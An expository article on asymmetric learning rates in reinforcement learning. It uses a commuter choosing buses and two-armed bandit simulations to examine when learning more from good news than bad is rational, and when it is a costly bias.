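# When learning more from good news than from bad is rational, and when it is a costly bias

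## The learning rule, and three standards for calling it rational

Asymmetric updating is learning in which good and bad surprises of equal size move an expectation by different amounts. For example, a commuter can take either of two buses to work and wants a seat. She estimates her chance of a seat on bus A at 0.5. If she gets a seat on it today, she will raise her estimate to 0.65, but if she has to stand, she will lower it only to 0.45. People often learn roughly this way in simple reward tasks. Lefebvre, Summerfield and Bogacz (2022), in *A Normative Account of Confirmation Bias During Reinforcement Learning*, note that researchers have also found unequal responses to good and bad outcomes in monkeys and rodents.

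It is not obvious that the commuter is making a mistake. At even odds, getting a seat and not getting one are equally informative about the bus, so it is hard to see why getting a seat should count three times as much. But she uses the number to pick a bus, and she can pick the right bus even if the number is wrong.

### The bandit task and the learning rule

The commuter faces a two-armed bandit, a task in which she chooses repeatedly between two options and must learn from experience how likely each is to give a reward. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a slang term for a slot machine. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019) uses a typical version, in which a player has a thousand plays on two slot machines. One machine pays out on 20% of plays and the other on 80%, but the player knows neither figure. Usually the player sees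 only what the chosen machine paid (partial feedback). In some versions the player also sees what the other machine would have paid (full feedback), as if a friend on bus B texted the commuter every morning to say whether there were seats. If a reward counts as 1 and no reward as 0, the player's expectation for an option is also an estimate of its chance of paying.

Call that expectation V and the outcome r. The prediction error is r − V, the outcome received minus the outcome expected, and the standard learning rule moves the expectation by a fixed fraction of it:

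V ← V + α(r − V)

The fraction α, between 0 and 1, is the learning rate. If V is 0.5 and α is 0.2, getting a seat produces a prediction error of +0.5 and raises V to 0.6. If the commuter stands the next morning, the error is −0.6 and V falls to 0.48.

Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner presented the rule at a conference in 1969 and published it in 1972, as a theory of how animals learn that a bell or a light predicts food. Siegel and Allan (1996), in *The widespread influence of the Rescorla-Wagner model*, trace it to the psychologist Leon Kamin's intuition that animals learn about events only to the extent that the events surprise them. In the original version, the animal adds up the predictions of every signal present, so it learns almost nothing about a light shown together with a bell that already predicts food. In a bandit task, there is only one option to evaluate at a time, so the sum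 has a single term. Engineers call the same formula the delta rule, and in much of the work on bandits it is called Q-learning.

Daw and Tobler (2014), in *Value Learning through Reinforcement*, rearrange the rule so that the new expectation equals (1 − α)V + αr, a weighted average of the old expectation and the latest outcome. With repeated updates, V becomes a running average of all past outcomes, with weights that decline exponentially with age. At α = 0.2, the latest morning has a weight of 0.2, the one before it 0.16, and the one before that 0.128. The learner never finishes learning, because each new outcome moves V by the same fraction of the error, however many mornings came before.

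The version with two learning rates changes one thing. It uses α+ when the surprise is good and α− when it is bad:

V ← V + α+(r − V) if r > V

V ← V + α−(r − V) if r < V

The commuter at the start has α+ = 0.3 and α− = 0.1, which gives an asymmetry ratio k = α+/α− of 3. A learner is optimistic if k is above 1 and pessimistic if it is below 1. Suppose she gets a seat one morning and stands the next. Her expectation goes from 0.5 to 0.65 and then to 0.585, whereas a learner with a single rate of 0.2 would finish at 0.48. If she stands first and then gets a seat, she finishes at 0.615 and the single-rate learner at 0.52. In both orders her expectation rises, even though one seat in two mornings is what she expected at the start.

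With full feedback, the learner can also update its expectation of the option it rejected, so the rule needs a second pair of learning rates. Godara (2025), in *Bias or Optimality?*, writes the rule with all four. These rates can describe the confirmation pattern, in which a learner learns more from good outcomes of the option it chose and from bad outcomes of the option it rejected. Such a learner favours evidence that it chose well, rather than good news in general.

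### From expectations to choices

A learning rule says nothing about what to do with the expectations. The simplest policy always takes the option with the higher V. Most models of people and animals use the softmax rule instead, which takes the higher-valued option more often but not always:

P(A) = exp(βV_A) / [exp(βV_A) + exp(βV_B)]

P(A), the probability of choosing A, depends only on β times the gap between the two values. When the commuter values both buses at 0.5, she picks each half the time. If getting a seat on bus A raises V_A to 0.65, the gap becomes 0.15, and with β = 5 the probability that she takes A tomorrow rises to 68%. For an even-handed learner, whose V_A would rise only to 0.6, the probability would be 62%. At β = 0, she picks each bus half the time whatever their values, and as β grows, she gets closer to always choosing the bus with the higher value.

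Papers define β in two opposite ways. Wilson and Collins multiply the values by β, as here, and call it the inverse temperature, so a high β means little noise. Lefebvre and colleagues divide the values by β and call it the temperature, so a high β means a lot of noise, and their β of 0.1 equals an inverse temperature of 10. *Devaluation of Unchosen Options* avoids the ambiguity by writing the inverse temperature as b. From here on, β is the inverse temperature, and figures from papers that use β for the temperature are converted.

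### Bayes' rule

To judge whether a learner changes its beliefs too much or too little, we need a standard for how much it should change them. The usual choice is Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

Suppose the commuter knows that the company runs either large buses on a line, with a free seat on 80% of mornings, or small ones, with a free seat on 20%. She thinks the two are equally likely, so she puts her chance of a seat at 0.5. She then gets a seat. Multiplying each prior probability by the chance of a seat gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 for large buses and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for small ones. After rescaling, she should believe the buses are large with probability 0.8. Her chance of a seat tomorrow is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If she had had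 to stand, it would have been 0.32. Her estimate moves by 0.18 in either case.

With less prior knowledge she might regard every chance between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. As Godara sets out, her estimate after s seats in n mornings should then be (s + 1)/(n + 2). It starts at 1/2, rises to 2/3 after one seat, and returns to 1/2 if she stands the next day. These updates fit the form of the Rescorla-Wagner rule, with a learning rate of 1/(n + 3). So the Bayesian learner in this task has the same learning rate for good and bad surprises, but that rate falls from 1/3 on the first morning to 1/100 after 97 mornings.

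The two learning rates are equal even without a flat prior. Someone who puts the chance of a seat at V expects to revise upwards with probability V and downwards with probability 1 − V. The two revisions must cancel on average, since otherwise she should already have changed her estimate. The ratio of the upward step to the downward step must therefore be 1 − V to V. The prediction errors, 1 − V after good news and V after bad, have the same ratio, so the learning rates are equal. The argument assumes a yes-or-no reward whose chance stays fixed. In other tasks, Bayes' rule can itself require a larger step after good news.

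### Three standards

Papers on this subject use "biased", "optimal" and "adaptive" as if they referred to a single standard. *The computational roots of positivity and confirmation biases in reinforcement learning* describes unequal learning rates as a distortion that produces over-optimistic expectations. *Evolving choice hysteresis in reinforcement learning* (2024) examines the adaptive value of the same inequality. Unequal learning rates can be both distorting and adaptive, because a learner can benefit from a false belief.

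Accuracy of belief is the strictest of the standards in use, and the commuter fails it. Suppose she rides bus A every day and the true chance of a seat is one half. Her expectation drifts upwards until the steps up and down cancel, which happens at 0.75. At that point, a seat raises it by 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075 and standing lowers it by 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075, so more experience does not correct the error. *Disappointment Aversion and Expectiles* (2025) proves more generally that, with unequal learning rates, the long-run value is an expectile of the rewards, the point at which weighted surpluses and shortfalls balance. That point is the ordinary average only when the weights are equal.

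The even-handed learner with a fixed rate does better. At α = 0.2 its expectation averages the correct 0.5 but fluctuates with a standard deviation of about 0.17. If the chances are stable, a learner whose rate falls as evidence builds up will do better still. "Optimism bias", meaning a tilt towards the desirable beyond what the evidence warrants, counts as an error only under this standard.

We can judge the commuter by the reward she earns, meaning how often she gets a seat. Suppose bus A has a seat on 60% of mornings and bus B on 40%. Her long-run expectations are about 0.82 and 0.67, both much too high, but she still ranks the buses correctly. If her expectations have settled near those figures and she always takes the bus with the higher one, she rides bus A every day, and a perfectly informed commuter could do no better.

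Beliefs that follow Bayes' rule can also lead to poor choices. Say she knows from long experience that bus B has a seat on 55% of mornings, a new line opens about which she knows nothing, and she has ten mornings left in the job. Bayes' rule with a flat prior gives the new line a 0.5 chance of a seat. If she acts on that estimate alone, she stays on bus B and expects 5.5 seats. If she instead tries the new line once, keeps taking it if she gets a seat and returns to bus B if she doesn't, she expects nearly 6.0, because a seat on the first try raises her estimate to 2/3 for the remaining nine mornings. Her beliefs follow Bayes' rule in both cases, so Godara separates Bayesian belief from Bayes-optimal choice, which maximises the sum of present and future reward and therefore takes into account what she can learn from a choice.

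Real learners also have limits. In many defences of asymmetric updating, the test is whether the rule earns more than the alternatives for a learner that chooses noisily or cannot lower its learning rate. Wilson and Collins describe the general approach as placing constraints such as limited computational resources on an otherwise ideal learner. When choices are noisy, the size of the gap between the two values matters as well as their order, because a learner who ranks the options correctly makes fewer mistakes when the gap is wider. Suppose seats are scarce, with chances of 0.2 on bus A and 0.1 on bus B, and β is 5. A commuter with correct values, which differ by 0.1, takes the better bus 62% of the time. The optimistic commuter's long-run values are about 0.43 and 0.25, and this wider gap leads her to take the better bus 71% of the time. She gets a seat more often, even though her beliefs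 are less accurate. Where seats are plentiful on both lines, the same asymmetry narrows the gap and she gets a seat less often. In simulations with full feedback, Lefebvre and colleagues find that plain averaging earns most when choices are noise-free, but learners with the confirmation pattern earn more than it does once choices are noisy.

This last standard is easy to meet, because almost any habit looks rational if we assume the right limit on the learner. In the scarce-seat example, an even-handed commuter with β near 9 would do just as well as the optimistic one with β of 5, so the optimist's asymmetry is worth having only if she cannot become less noisy. A defence based on such a limit is therefore only as good as the independent evidence that the learner has it, and that removing it would leave her worse off than keeping the bias.

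### Optimism at the start, in the updating, and on purpose

A learner can look optimistic without learning unequally from good and bad news, because it may have started with a high expectation. Suppose an even-handed commuter with α = 0.2 starts out putting her chance of a seat on the bus at 0.9, when the true chance is 0.5. After ten mornings her average expectation is down to 0.54. By then the commuter with unequal rates, who started at the correct 0.5, has climbed to 0.72. Stankevicius, Huys and colleagues (2014), in *Optimism as a Prior Belief about the Probability of Future Reward*, base their test on this difference. The influence of a prior should fade as evidence comes in, while a bias in learning should persist or even grow. How quickly a prior fades depends on how firmly the learner holds it. A Bayesian whose starting estimate of 0.9 carries the weight of ten earlier mornings will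 still be at 0.7 after ten more mornings, five of them with a seat.

Optimism can also be a deliberate method of exploring. Designers of learning algorithms sometimes add a bonus to the value of options the algorithm has rarely tried, so that it samples them before settling on one. The bonus affects the choice but leaves the estimate unchanged. Or they set every starting value too high, so that each option the algorithm tries yields less than expected and it moves on to the next. These starting values look just like an optimistic prior, except that the designer need not believe them. Both methods use optimism to gather information, so they can help only where the algorithm must choose an option to learn about it. Under full feedback the commuter learns about both buses whichever one she takes, so, as Godara points out, the best choice is simply the one with the higher expected reward today.

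## How unequal learning rates change values, choices and rewards

If a bus has a free seat on half of all mornings, a commuter who learns three times as fast from good news as from bad (k = 3) will come to expect a seat on three quarters of mornings. We can use the formula that gives this figure to work out when such an expectation will help her choose between buses.

### The long-run value of an option

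Take an option that pays 1 with probability p and otherwise nothing. A reward moves the expectation up by α+(1 − V), and a missing reward moves it down by α−V. The expectation stops drifting where the two movements cancel on average:

pα+(1 − V) = (1 − p)α−V

Dividing by α− and solving for V gives the long-run value, V*:

V* = kp / (kp + 1 − p)

The average expectation a learner ends up with depends only on the ratio of its two learning rates. A learner with rates of 0.03 and 0.01 reaches the same average as the commuter with rates of 0.3 and 0.1, but takes about ten times as long.

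The formula is simpler when written in terms of the odds of a reward, p/(1 − p). In the long run, the learner's estimate of the odds is k times the true odds. For example, an option that pays 80% of the time has odds of 4, and a learner with k = 3 estimates them as 12, which is a chance of 0.92. The log odds of every option therefore shift by the same amount, ln k, which is positive for an optimist and negative for a pessimist.

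An equal shift in log-odds is a large step in the middle of the probability scale and a small one near the ends:

| True chance of reward | V* if k = 1/3 | V* if k = 1 | V* if k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.96 |

The values rise with the true chance in every column, so both the optimist and the pessimist still rank the options correctly. But the optimist spreads out the values of the two poor options at the top of the table and squeezes together those of the two rich ones at the bottom, while the pessimist does the reverse.

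These values are averages, and a learner's expectation fluctuates around them. For a bus with a seat on half of all mornings, the expectation of a learner with rates of 0.3 and 0.1 varies around 0.75 with a standard deviation of about 0.13, compared with about 0.04 for rates of 0.03 and 0.01. The formula also assumes that the learner keeps observing the option. If the commuter observes only the bus she takes, a few bad mornings can lead her to stop taking it, and her expectation then stays at its lowered value.

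### The gap between two options

Under the softmax rule, the chance of picking the better option depends on the gap between the two values. If o1 and o2 are the odds of the better and the worse option, the gap is

V1* − V2* = k(o1 − o2) / [(1 + ko1)(1 + ko2)]

It shrinks to nothing when k is very large, because both values approach 1, and when k is very small, because both approach 0. In between it has one peak. Setting the derivative with respect to k to zero leaves k²o1o2 = 1, so the gap is widest at

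k = √[(1 − p1)(1 − p2) / (p1p2)]

If two options have reward chances of 0.1 and 0.2, the best ratio of the good-news learning rate to the bad-news rate is 6. The learner then values the options at 0.4 and 0.6, which doubles the true gap. For chances of 0.8 and 0.9, the best ratio is 1/6, and the values are again 0.4 and 0.6. In both cases, the best ratio centers the two values on one half, where the gap between them is largest. If the chances already lie evenly around one half, such as 0.25 and 0.75, the best ratio is 1.

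So an optimist does badly where rewards are common. Suppose two buses have a seat on 80% and 90% of mornings, and the commuter's inverse temperature β is 5. With k = 1, the gap between the buses' learned values is 0.10, and she takes the better bus about 62% of the time. With k = 3, the gap falls to 0.04 and she takes it 55% of the time. With k = 1/3, the gap is 0.18 and she takes it 71% of the time. Fluctuations in the learned values reduce the pessimist's advantage. If she learns about both buses every morning, with learning rates of 0.1 and 0.3, the 71% drops to about 67%, while the other two percentages hardly change.

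The loss in reward is small because the worse bus is nearly as good as the better one. The optimist gets a seat on 85.5% of mornings, the even-handed commuter on 86.2% and the pessimist on 87.1%.

Cazé and van der Meer (2010) presented this result at a conference, in *Adaptive properties of differential learning rates for positive and negative outcomes*, and published a full article under the same title in 2013. They compared a learner that learned more from gains, one that learned more from losses and one that learned equally from both. The gain learner did best when the chances of reward were 0.1 and 0.2, and the loss learner did best when they were 0.8 and 0.9. The result held under both softmax and the ε-greedy rule, in which the learner takes the higher-valued option except on a fixed share of trials, when it picks at random.

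No fixed ratio suits both kinds of task, so the 2013 article adds a learner that adjusts the balance between its two rates from experience. Such a learner only needs to track its average reward r̄ and set the ratio k to (1 − r̄)/r̄. An average of 0.15 gives a ratio of 5.7, close to the ideal 6 for reward chances of 0.1 and 0.2. An average of 0.85 gives 0.18, close to 1/6. People do not seem to make this adjustment. In the experiments that Lefebvre and colleagues cite, participants had similar learning rates whether rewards were rare or common.

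Bavard and Théro (2018) published a replication with open code, *[Re] Adaptive properties of differential learning rates for positive and negative outcomes*, in ReScience, a journal for replications of computational work. The most recent confirmation, *Deterministic dynamics of distributional multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Bergerot, Romanczuk and Barfuss, 2026), reports a best ratio close to 5 for chances of 0.3 and 0.1, and close to 0.2 for chances of 0.9 and 0.7. The formula above gives 4.6 and 0.22.

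### When optimism reverses the order

With yes-or-no rewards of equal size, V* always rises with p, so unequal learning rates cannot, on average, make the learner value the worse option above the better one. This ranking error becomes possible when one option is riskier than the other.

Suppose bus C always has a seat for half of the ride, which the commuter counts as 0.5. Bus D has a seat for the whole ride on 30% of mornings and none on the rest. Bus C soon stops surprising her, so she values it at 0.5 whatever her learning rates are. Bus D surprises her every morning, and with k = 3 she comes to value it at 0.9/(0.9 + 0.7) = 0.56, so she prefers it to bus C.

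This mistake reduces her reward far more than confusing two good buses does. If she always takes the bus she values more, she earns 0.3 a morning instead of 0.5. With β = 5, she takes bus D 58% of the time and earns 0.38, whereas an even-handed commuter takes bus D 27% of the time and earns 0.45. The optimist would earn even less if she chose less noisily, because she would follow her mistaken ranking more often.

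An optimist prefers this kind of gamble to a sure 0.5 whenever the chance of winning exceeds 1/(k + 1), or 25% when k = 3. A pessimist with k = 1/3 makes the opposite mistake and turns down a 70% chance of a full seat, because she values that chance at only 0.44. So the best ratio for telling two yes-or-no options apart can be a bad one for deciding whether to gamble.

### Learning about both options

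With full feedback, a learner can treat the two options differently. The confirmation pattern applies a ratio of k to the chosen option and 1/k to the rejected one. This raises the chosen option's log-odds by ln k and lowers the rejected option's by the same amount, widening the gap between them. In the rich pair of buses, at β = 5, the commuter took the better bus 55% of the time when k = 3 for both options. The same calculation with average values gives about 77% for the confirmation pattern with k = 3.

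Lefebvre and colleagues simulated this pattern in two-armed bandits with full feedback. They used all 45 pairs of unequal reward chances between 0.05 and 0.95, in steps of 0.1, and tasks of 4 to 1,024 choices. Each learner started by valuing both options at 0.5. It had one learning rate for confirming news (good for the chosen option, bad for the rejected one) and another for disconfirming news. The simulations covered every combination of the two rates from 0.05 to 0.95.

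They compared the best of these learners with one that averages all past rewards for each option. In stable tasks of 1,024 choices, the results depended on how noisily the learners chose:

| Inverse temperature | Best rate for confirming news | Best rate for disconfirming news | Reward compared with averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.10 | 0.05 | about 0.2% lower |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 1.6% higher |
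| 5 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 4.6% higher |
| 3.3 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 5.5% higher |

The best ratio rises from 2 without noise to 7 at the highest noise level, because a noisier learner needs a wider gap. The gains somewhat overstate the bias's benefit, since the best pair of rates was picked separately for each noise level, while the averaging rule has nothing to tune. The gains also cannot keep growing, because when choices become almost random, the learner's beliefs hardly matter and all the rules earn the same.

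Unlike plain optimism, the confirmation pattern helped whether both options' chances of reward were below one half or above it. When Lefebvre and colleagues gave the learner one rate for good news and another for bad, and used the same two rates for both options, they reproduced Cazé and van der Meer's result that optimism works better in poor tasks and pessimism in rich ones. The confirmation pattern is therefore safer for a learner that doesn't know which kind of task it faces.

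Too strong a bias toward good news does harm, however. Three learners chose between options with reward probabilities of 0.65 and 0.35. The unbiased learner had a learning rate of 0.25 for both good and bad news. The moderately biased one had rates of 0.35 for good news and 0.15 for bad, and the severely biased one had 0.45 and 0.05. The moderately biased learner chose best, even though it valued the better option at about 0.8, above its true 0.65.

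The severe learner can get stuck preferring the worse option. If the worse option is rewarded several times early on, the learner may start to prefer it. From then on, it gives little weight to that option's failures or to the successes of the better option, which it now rejects. If it always takes the option it values more, its values settle at 0.83 for the worse option and 0.17 for the better one, a gap that chance will rarely reverse. The moderate learner's values settle at 0.56 and 0.44, and a few outcomes are enough to reverse them.

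Lefebvre and colleagues derive the threshold above which a false belief can sustain itself. For a learner without choice noise, k must exceed the square root of o1/o2, the ratio of the two options' odds. With chances of 0.65 and 0.35, the threshold is about 1.9, so the moderate learner, at 2.3, is just above it. The threshold falls as the options become more alike, so false beliefs are easiest to keep when each wrong choice loses the least reward.

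Another simulation used a model in which the learner gathers evidence until the evidence reaches a threshold, and decides faster when the two values are further apart. Even a severe bias increased the reward earned per unit of time, though not per choice, because the learner made its mistakes quickly and moved on. This may not hold where an error loses more than a success gains.

### Could the learner simply be less noisy?

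In the earlier example with scarce seats, an even-handed commuter who chose less noisily did as well as the optimist. Lefebvre and colleagues held noise equal across learners, and they acknowledge that the same objection applies to the confirmation pattern.

Comparing the gap in learned values with its fluctuations supports the objection. Suppose two options have reward chances of 0.1 and 0.2, and an optimistic learner sees the outcomes of both, learning at a rate of 0.3 from good news and 0.1 from bad. The gap between its values for the two options averages 0.18, with a standard deviation of 0.23 across trials. An even-handed learner with a rate of 0.13 adapts about as fast, because bad news is so common in this task that the optimist mostly uses its lower rate. The even-handed learner's gap averages 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.13. The ratio of average gap to standard deviation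 is almost the same for both, 0.77 for the optimist and 0.76 for the even-handed learner, so they should find the better option about equally often if they always take the one they value more. The unequal rates enlarge the gap and its fluctuations by about the same factor, which has much the same effect as raising β.

This may also explain part of the advantage that Cazé and van der Meer found under the ε-greedy rule, where the size of the gap between the options' values has no direct effect on choice. An optimist in a poor task learns slowly most of the time, and slow learning alone makes its ranking of the options steadier.

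Letting the learning rate fall is a different remedy, and it does not address noisy choice. The averaging rule in the table above does this, with a rate of 1/t on trial t. Its values settle close to the true chances, but a noisy learner must then choose using only the true gap between them, so averaging does worse than the biased rule at every noise level above zero.

*Evolving choice hysteresis in reinforcement learning* describes simulations with partial feedback in which inverse temperature evolved together with the learning rates, so evolution could reduce the noise in choice. Each population had 1,000 learners, and each learner made 160 choices. The 50 learners that chose the better option least often had no descendants, the 50 that chose it most often had two each, and the rest had one. Each simulation ran for 200 generations and was repeated 100 times for each task. In most of the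 tasks, inverse temperature could rise high enough to make choice practically free of noise.

Optimism still evolved in every run of every stable task except the richest, which had reward chances of 0.45 and 0.95. In that task, pessimism evolved in 64% of runs. Optimism was also weaker in richer tasks. On average, α+ exceeded α− by 0.52 when the chances were 0.05 and 0.55, and by 0.21 when they were 0.25 and 0.75, but it was 0.03 lower than α− in the richest task.

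The direction of that trend fits the gap formula, but the amounts do not. Under the formula, equal learning rates are best for chances of 0.25 and 0.75, while strong pessimism, with a ratio of about 1/4, is best for 0.45 and 0.95. Partial feedback probably explains the difference. Once a learner prefers the better option, it seldom samples the other, whose estimated value stays near where early outcomes left it. Optimism then mainly raises the value of the chosen option, which brings some of the benefit of the confirmation pattern. Lefebvre and colleagues noticed the same effect in their simulations, where rich tasks required less pessimism with partial feedback than with full feedback.

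Learning fast at first and then holding on also has an advantage. In a task of 20 choices, a high α+ lets the learner settle on a good option after a few rewards, and a low α− keeps it there through bad luck. In evolutionary simulations that varied the number of choices per pair of options, α+ exceeded α− by 0.40 when the learner met a new pair every 5 choices, but by only 0.15 when it had 80 choices with each pair. An even-handed learner with a fixed rate has to use the same rate to settle on an option and to stay with it. If its rate started high and then fell, it could also do both, but the evolving learners did not have that option.

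When Lefebvre and colleagues tested a falling learning rate, the learner could not reduce its choice noise. The evolutionary study let learners reduce their noise, but their learning rates could not fall. Averaging won when learners had neither limit, in the noise-free condition with full feedback, though by only 0.2%. The case for asymmetric updating in stable tasks with yes-or-no rewards therefore depends on learners having at least one of these limits. Irreducible noise is plausible for people, who choose inconsistently even when they see both outcomes and have no need to explore. It is much harder to assume for a computer program that can choose the higher value every time.

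### When the chances change

A falling learning rate becomes a handicap when the chances change, because old outcomes then mislead. Optimists are also slow to notice when the chances get worse. Suppose a bus that had a free seat on 80% of mornings suddenly has one on only 20%. An optimistic commuter, with a learning rate of 0.3 for good news and 0.1 for bad, starts with an expectation of 0.92, which takes 13 mornings, on average, to fall below one half. It takes 4 mornings for an even-handed commuter with a rate of 0.2 for both, and only 1 for a pessimist with rates of 0.1 for good news and 0.3 for bad.

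Whether that delay matters depends on how often such changes happen. *Evolving choice hysteresis in reinforcement learning* also tested tasks in which the better and worse options swapped places. With one swap in 160 choices, optimism evolved in 84% to 100% of runs, depending on how regular the timing was. With 7 swaps, the range was 52% to 96%. With 31, about one every five choices, pessimism evolved every time. When swaps are this frequent and an option that has been giving rewards often suddenly fails, the options have probably just swapped.

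Occasional reversals leave most of the advantage in place. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Understanding Learning and Choice Under Uncertainty* (2025) reports simulations of a task in which the two options swap reward chances once. Across many combinations of learning rates, the more α+ exceeded α−, the more often the learner chose the better option. The correlation was 0.70 with reward chances of 0.8 and 0.2, and 0.90 with chances of 0.4 and 0.1. Rewards are scarcer in the second case, where the gap formula also favours optimism.

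With full feedback, Lefebvre and colleagues tested tasks in which the chances of reward reversed once, reversed three times or drifted at random. When choices were very noisy, the confirmation pattern earned more than the best single learning rate in all three tasks. Without noise, no biased combination of learning rates earned significantly more than the best unbiased one, and strong biases earned less. In their example, a ratio of about 3 between the learning rates, estimated from human participants, raises reward in many of the noisy tasks but lowers it when a learner chooses accurately in a changing environment.

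Frequent change also calls for faster learning from both good and bad news. *Learning environment-specific learning rates* (2024) ran simulations across 99 learning rates and 99 inverse temperatures. With a single learning rate, the value that earned the most reward was higher in the volatile task than in the stable one, and adding a second rate gave similar results. A higher α− in a volatile task may therefore partly reflect a need to learn faster from all outcomes, and only its size relative to α+ counts as pessimism.

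### Risk

In the choice between buses C and D, optimism led to a bad gamble. But with partial feedback, an even-handed learner tends to make the opposite error. Suppose bus D has a full seat on 60% of mornings, so it is better than the sure half on bus C. An even-handed commuter with a learning rate of 0.2, who values bus D correctly at 0.6, lowers that value to 0.48 after a single morning without a seat. If she always takes the bus with the higher value, she goes back to bus C and never finds out that she was unlucky. An optimist with rates of 0.3 for good news and 0.1 for bad values bus D at 0.82 on average, and from that value she leaves only after five bad mornings in a row.

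Homma and Takezawa (2024), in *Risk preference as an outcome of evolutionarily adaptive learning mechanisms*, simulated the evolution of the two learning rates and the inverse temperature over 5,000 generations of learners facing such choices. The learners saw only the outcome of the option they chose. Each option's rewards were drawn from a bell curve, which was wide for the risky option and narrow for the safe one. The safe option had the higher average reward in 35 tasks, and the risky option did in another 35.

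Where the safe option gave more reward, learners evolved to be pessimistic, with an average α− between 0.63 and 0.93. Where the risky option gave more reward, learners evolved to be optimistic in all but three tasks, and α− fell below 0.25 in most. In these tasks, ignoring bad outcomes mattered more than learning readily from good ones. Small changes in α− had large effects, but learners with very different values of α+ chose about equally well.

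Homma and Takezawa then gave each population four tasks, some of which could reward caution and others risk. Optimism evolved on average whenever at least one of the four rewarded risk. Learners can find a good safe option with almost any pair of learning rates unless α− is close to zero, but they find a good risky one only if they keep trying it after bad outcomes. With α− averaging between 0.13 and 0.32, the evolved learners mostly chose well in both kinds of task. The same optimistic pair of rates can therefore work for a learner that doesn't know in advance whether a task will reward risk.

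This is weaker support for asymmetric updating than it looks, because learners with a single learning rate performed about as well as those with two when that rate evolved together with the inverse temperature. A low rate for all news also stops a few bad outcomes from putting the learner off a good gamble, and choosing a little more randomly (a lower inverse temperature) gives the learner another chance to try it.

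Gambles can also do harm later. Bergerot and colleagues simulated a learner that could take a safe reward of 0.5 at each step or a risky reward of 1. The risky choice had a 20% chance of ruining the environment, which then gave no reward until it recovered. Recovery had a 10% chance of happening at each step in which the learner chose the safe action. They modelled optimism by giving extra weight to the better outcomes in the learner's forecast, which they prove matches unequal learning rates in the bandit task. When the learner discounted rewards by 10% per step, an optimistic weight of 4 or more made risk-taking the only stable habit. With that discount, the two habits are worth almost the same, 0.51 for the risky one and 0.50 for the safe one. But over the long run the risky habit averages only a third of a unit per step, and a strong optimist would keep to it even if it began to give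 distant rewards more weight.

The risk can also come from another learner's choices. In Bergerot and colleagues' version of the Stag Hunt, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets −2 and the defector gets 1. Against a partner who cooperates half the time, both choices have an average payoff of 0.5, so an even-handed learner has no reason to prefer either. By the formula for V*, an optimist with k = 4 overestimates the partner's chance of cooperating as 0.8. Cooperation then seems worth 2.0 and defection 0.8, and a pair of such optimists learns to cooperate, which gives each of them 3. In the prisoner's dilemma, defection has the higher payoff whatever the partner does, and the learners defected at every level of optimism.

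## When a perfectly rational learner moves more on good news

In the commuter's task, Bayes' rule moves her estimate by the same fraction of the error after good and bad news. That equality assumes that every outcome comes from the bus she chose. Suppose instead that on some mornings the trains break down and their passengers fill every bus. She may then have to stand because of the trains, but she can get a seat only on a normal morning, when her bus has room. She should therefore learn more about the quality of the bus from getting a seat than from standing.

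### A hidden agent that forces losses

For example, a player might think a slot machine is equally likely to be a good one, which pays on 70% of plays, or a poor one, which pays on 30%. On half of all plays, an agent forces a loss, whatever the machine would have paid. The player knows how often the agent acts but never sees it act.

A good machine therefore produces a win on 35% of plays and a poor one on 15%. By Bayes' rule, a win raises the probability that the machine is good from 0.50 to 0.35/(0.35 + 0.15) = 0.70. A loss lowers it only to 0.65/(0.65 + 0.85) = 0.43. The win changes the probability by 0.20 and the loss by 0.067, a third as much.

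The factor of three comes from the causes of a loss. Only the machine can produce a win, but the agent is behind two losses in three, so a loss deserves a third of the weight. More generally, if the agent acts with probability h and the player expects the machine alone to pay with probability V, the asymmetry ratio is

k = 1 + h / [(1 − h)(1 − V)]

With no agent, k is 1. With h = 0.5, k rises from 3 when V is 0.5 to 4.3 when V is 0.7, because she can more easily blame the agent for a loss on a machine she already trusts.

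These unequal rates apply only to her estimate of the machine. Her estimated chance of actually winning starts at 25%, rises to 29% after a win and falls to 23.7% after a loss. Both changes are 5.3% of the prediction error, as they should be under the earlier argument for equal learning rates. So even when a hidden cause justifies learning more about the machine from wins, it doesn't justify expecting to win more often than she does.

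### Why a rational learner's beliefs do not drift

The player's belief takes small steps down more often than large steps up. She wins 25% of plays and loses 75%, so her expected change is 0.25 × 0.20 − 0.75 × 0.067 = 0. As with the commuter's estimate, a Bayesian learner's expected change is always zero, because if she expected her belief to rise or fall on average, she should already have changed it.

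This gives a test for bias that comparing the sizes of the steps cannot. A player tries many machines, half of them good, and estimates before and after each play how likely the machine is to be good. If she is rational, her estimates will rise on average for the good machines and fall for the poor ones, leaving the average across all machines unchanged. If that overall average rises, she is giving too much weight to good news or too little to bad.

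The test works only if the mix of machines matches what she had reason to expect. If 80% of the machines are good and she expected half, her average should rise. It also works only if she is right about the agent:

| The player assumes | The truth | Average change in belief after the first play |
|---|---|---|
| An agent on half of plays | An agent on half of plays | 0 |
| An agent on half of plays | No agent | +0.067 |
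| No agent | No agent | 0 |
| No agent | An agent on half of plays | −0.10 |

In the last row, the even-handed player is the one whose beliefs drift, because she blames the machine for the agent's losses.

More experience may not correct either mistake. Suppose there is no agent and a poor machine gives 30 wins in 100 plays. A player who believes in the agent expects about 35 wins from a good machine and 15 from a poor one, so she puts the odds that this machine is good at more than 700 to 1. She will come to value good and poor machines almost equally, which will lose her many wins if her choices are partly random. She could avoid this by allowing from the start that there may be no agent. A good machine would then soon give her evidence that there is none, because nobody wins 70% of plays while an agent is cancelling half of them.

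### Blaming the bandit

Dorfman, Bhui and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Inference About Good and Bad Outcomes*, tested whether people learn this way. Online participants imagined mining for gold and chose repeatedly between two mines. For example, one mine might give gold 30% of the time and the other 70%, with rocks otherwise. In some rounds a bandit could make the outcome worse, and in others a tycoon could make it better. Participants learned more from gold than from rocks when the bandit could intervene, and more from rocks when the tycoon could. Both effects appeared whether or not participants knew how often the character intervened. Participants learned less from outcomes they believed the character had caused, but they still learned something from them.

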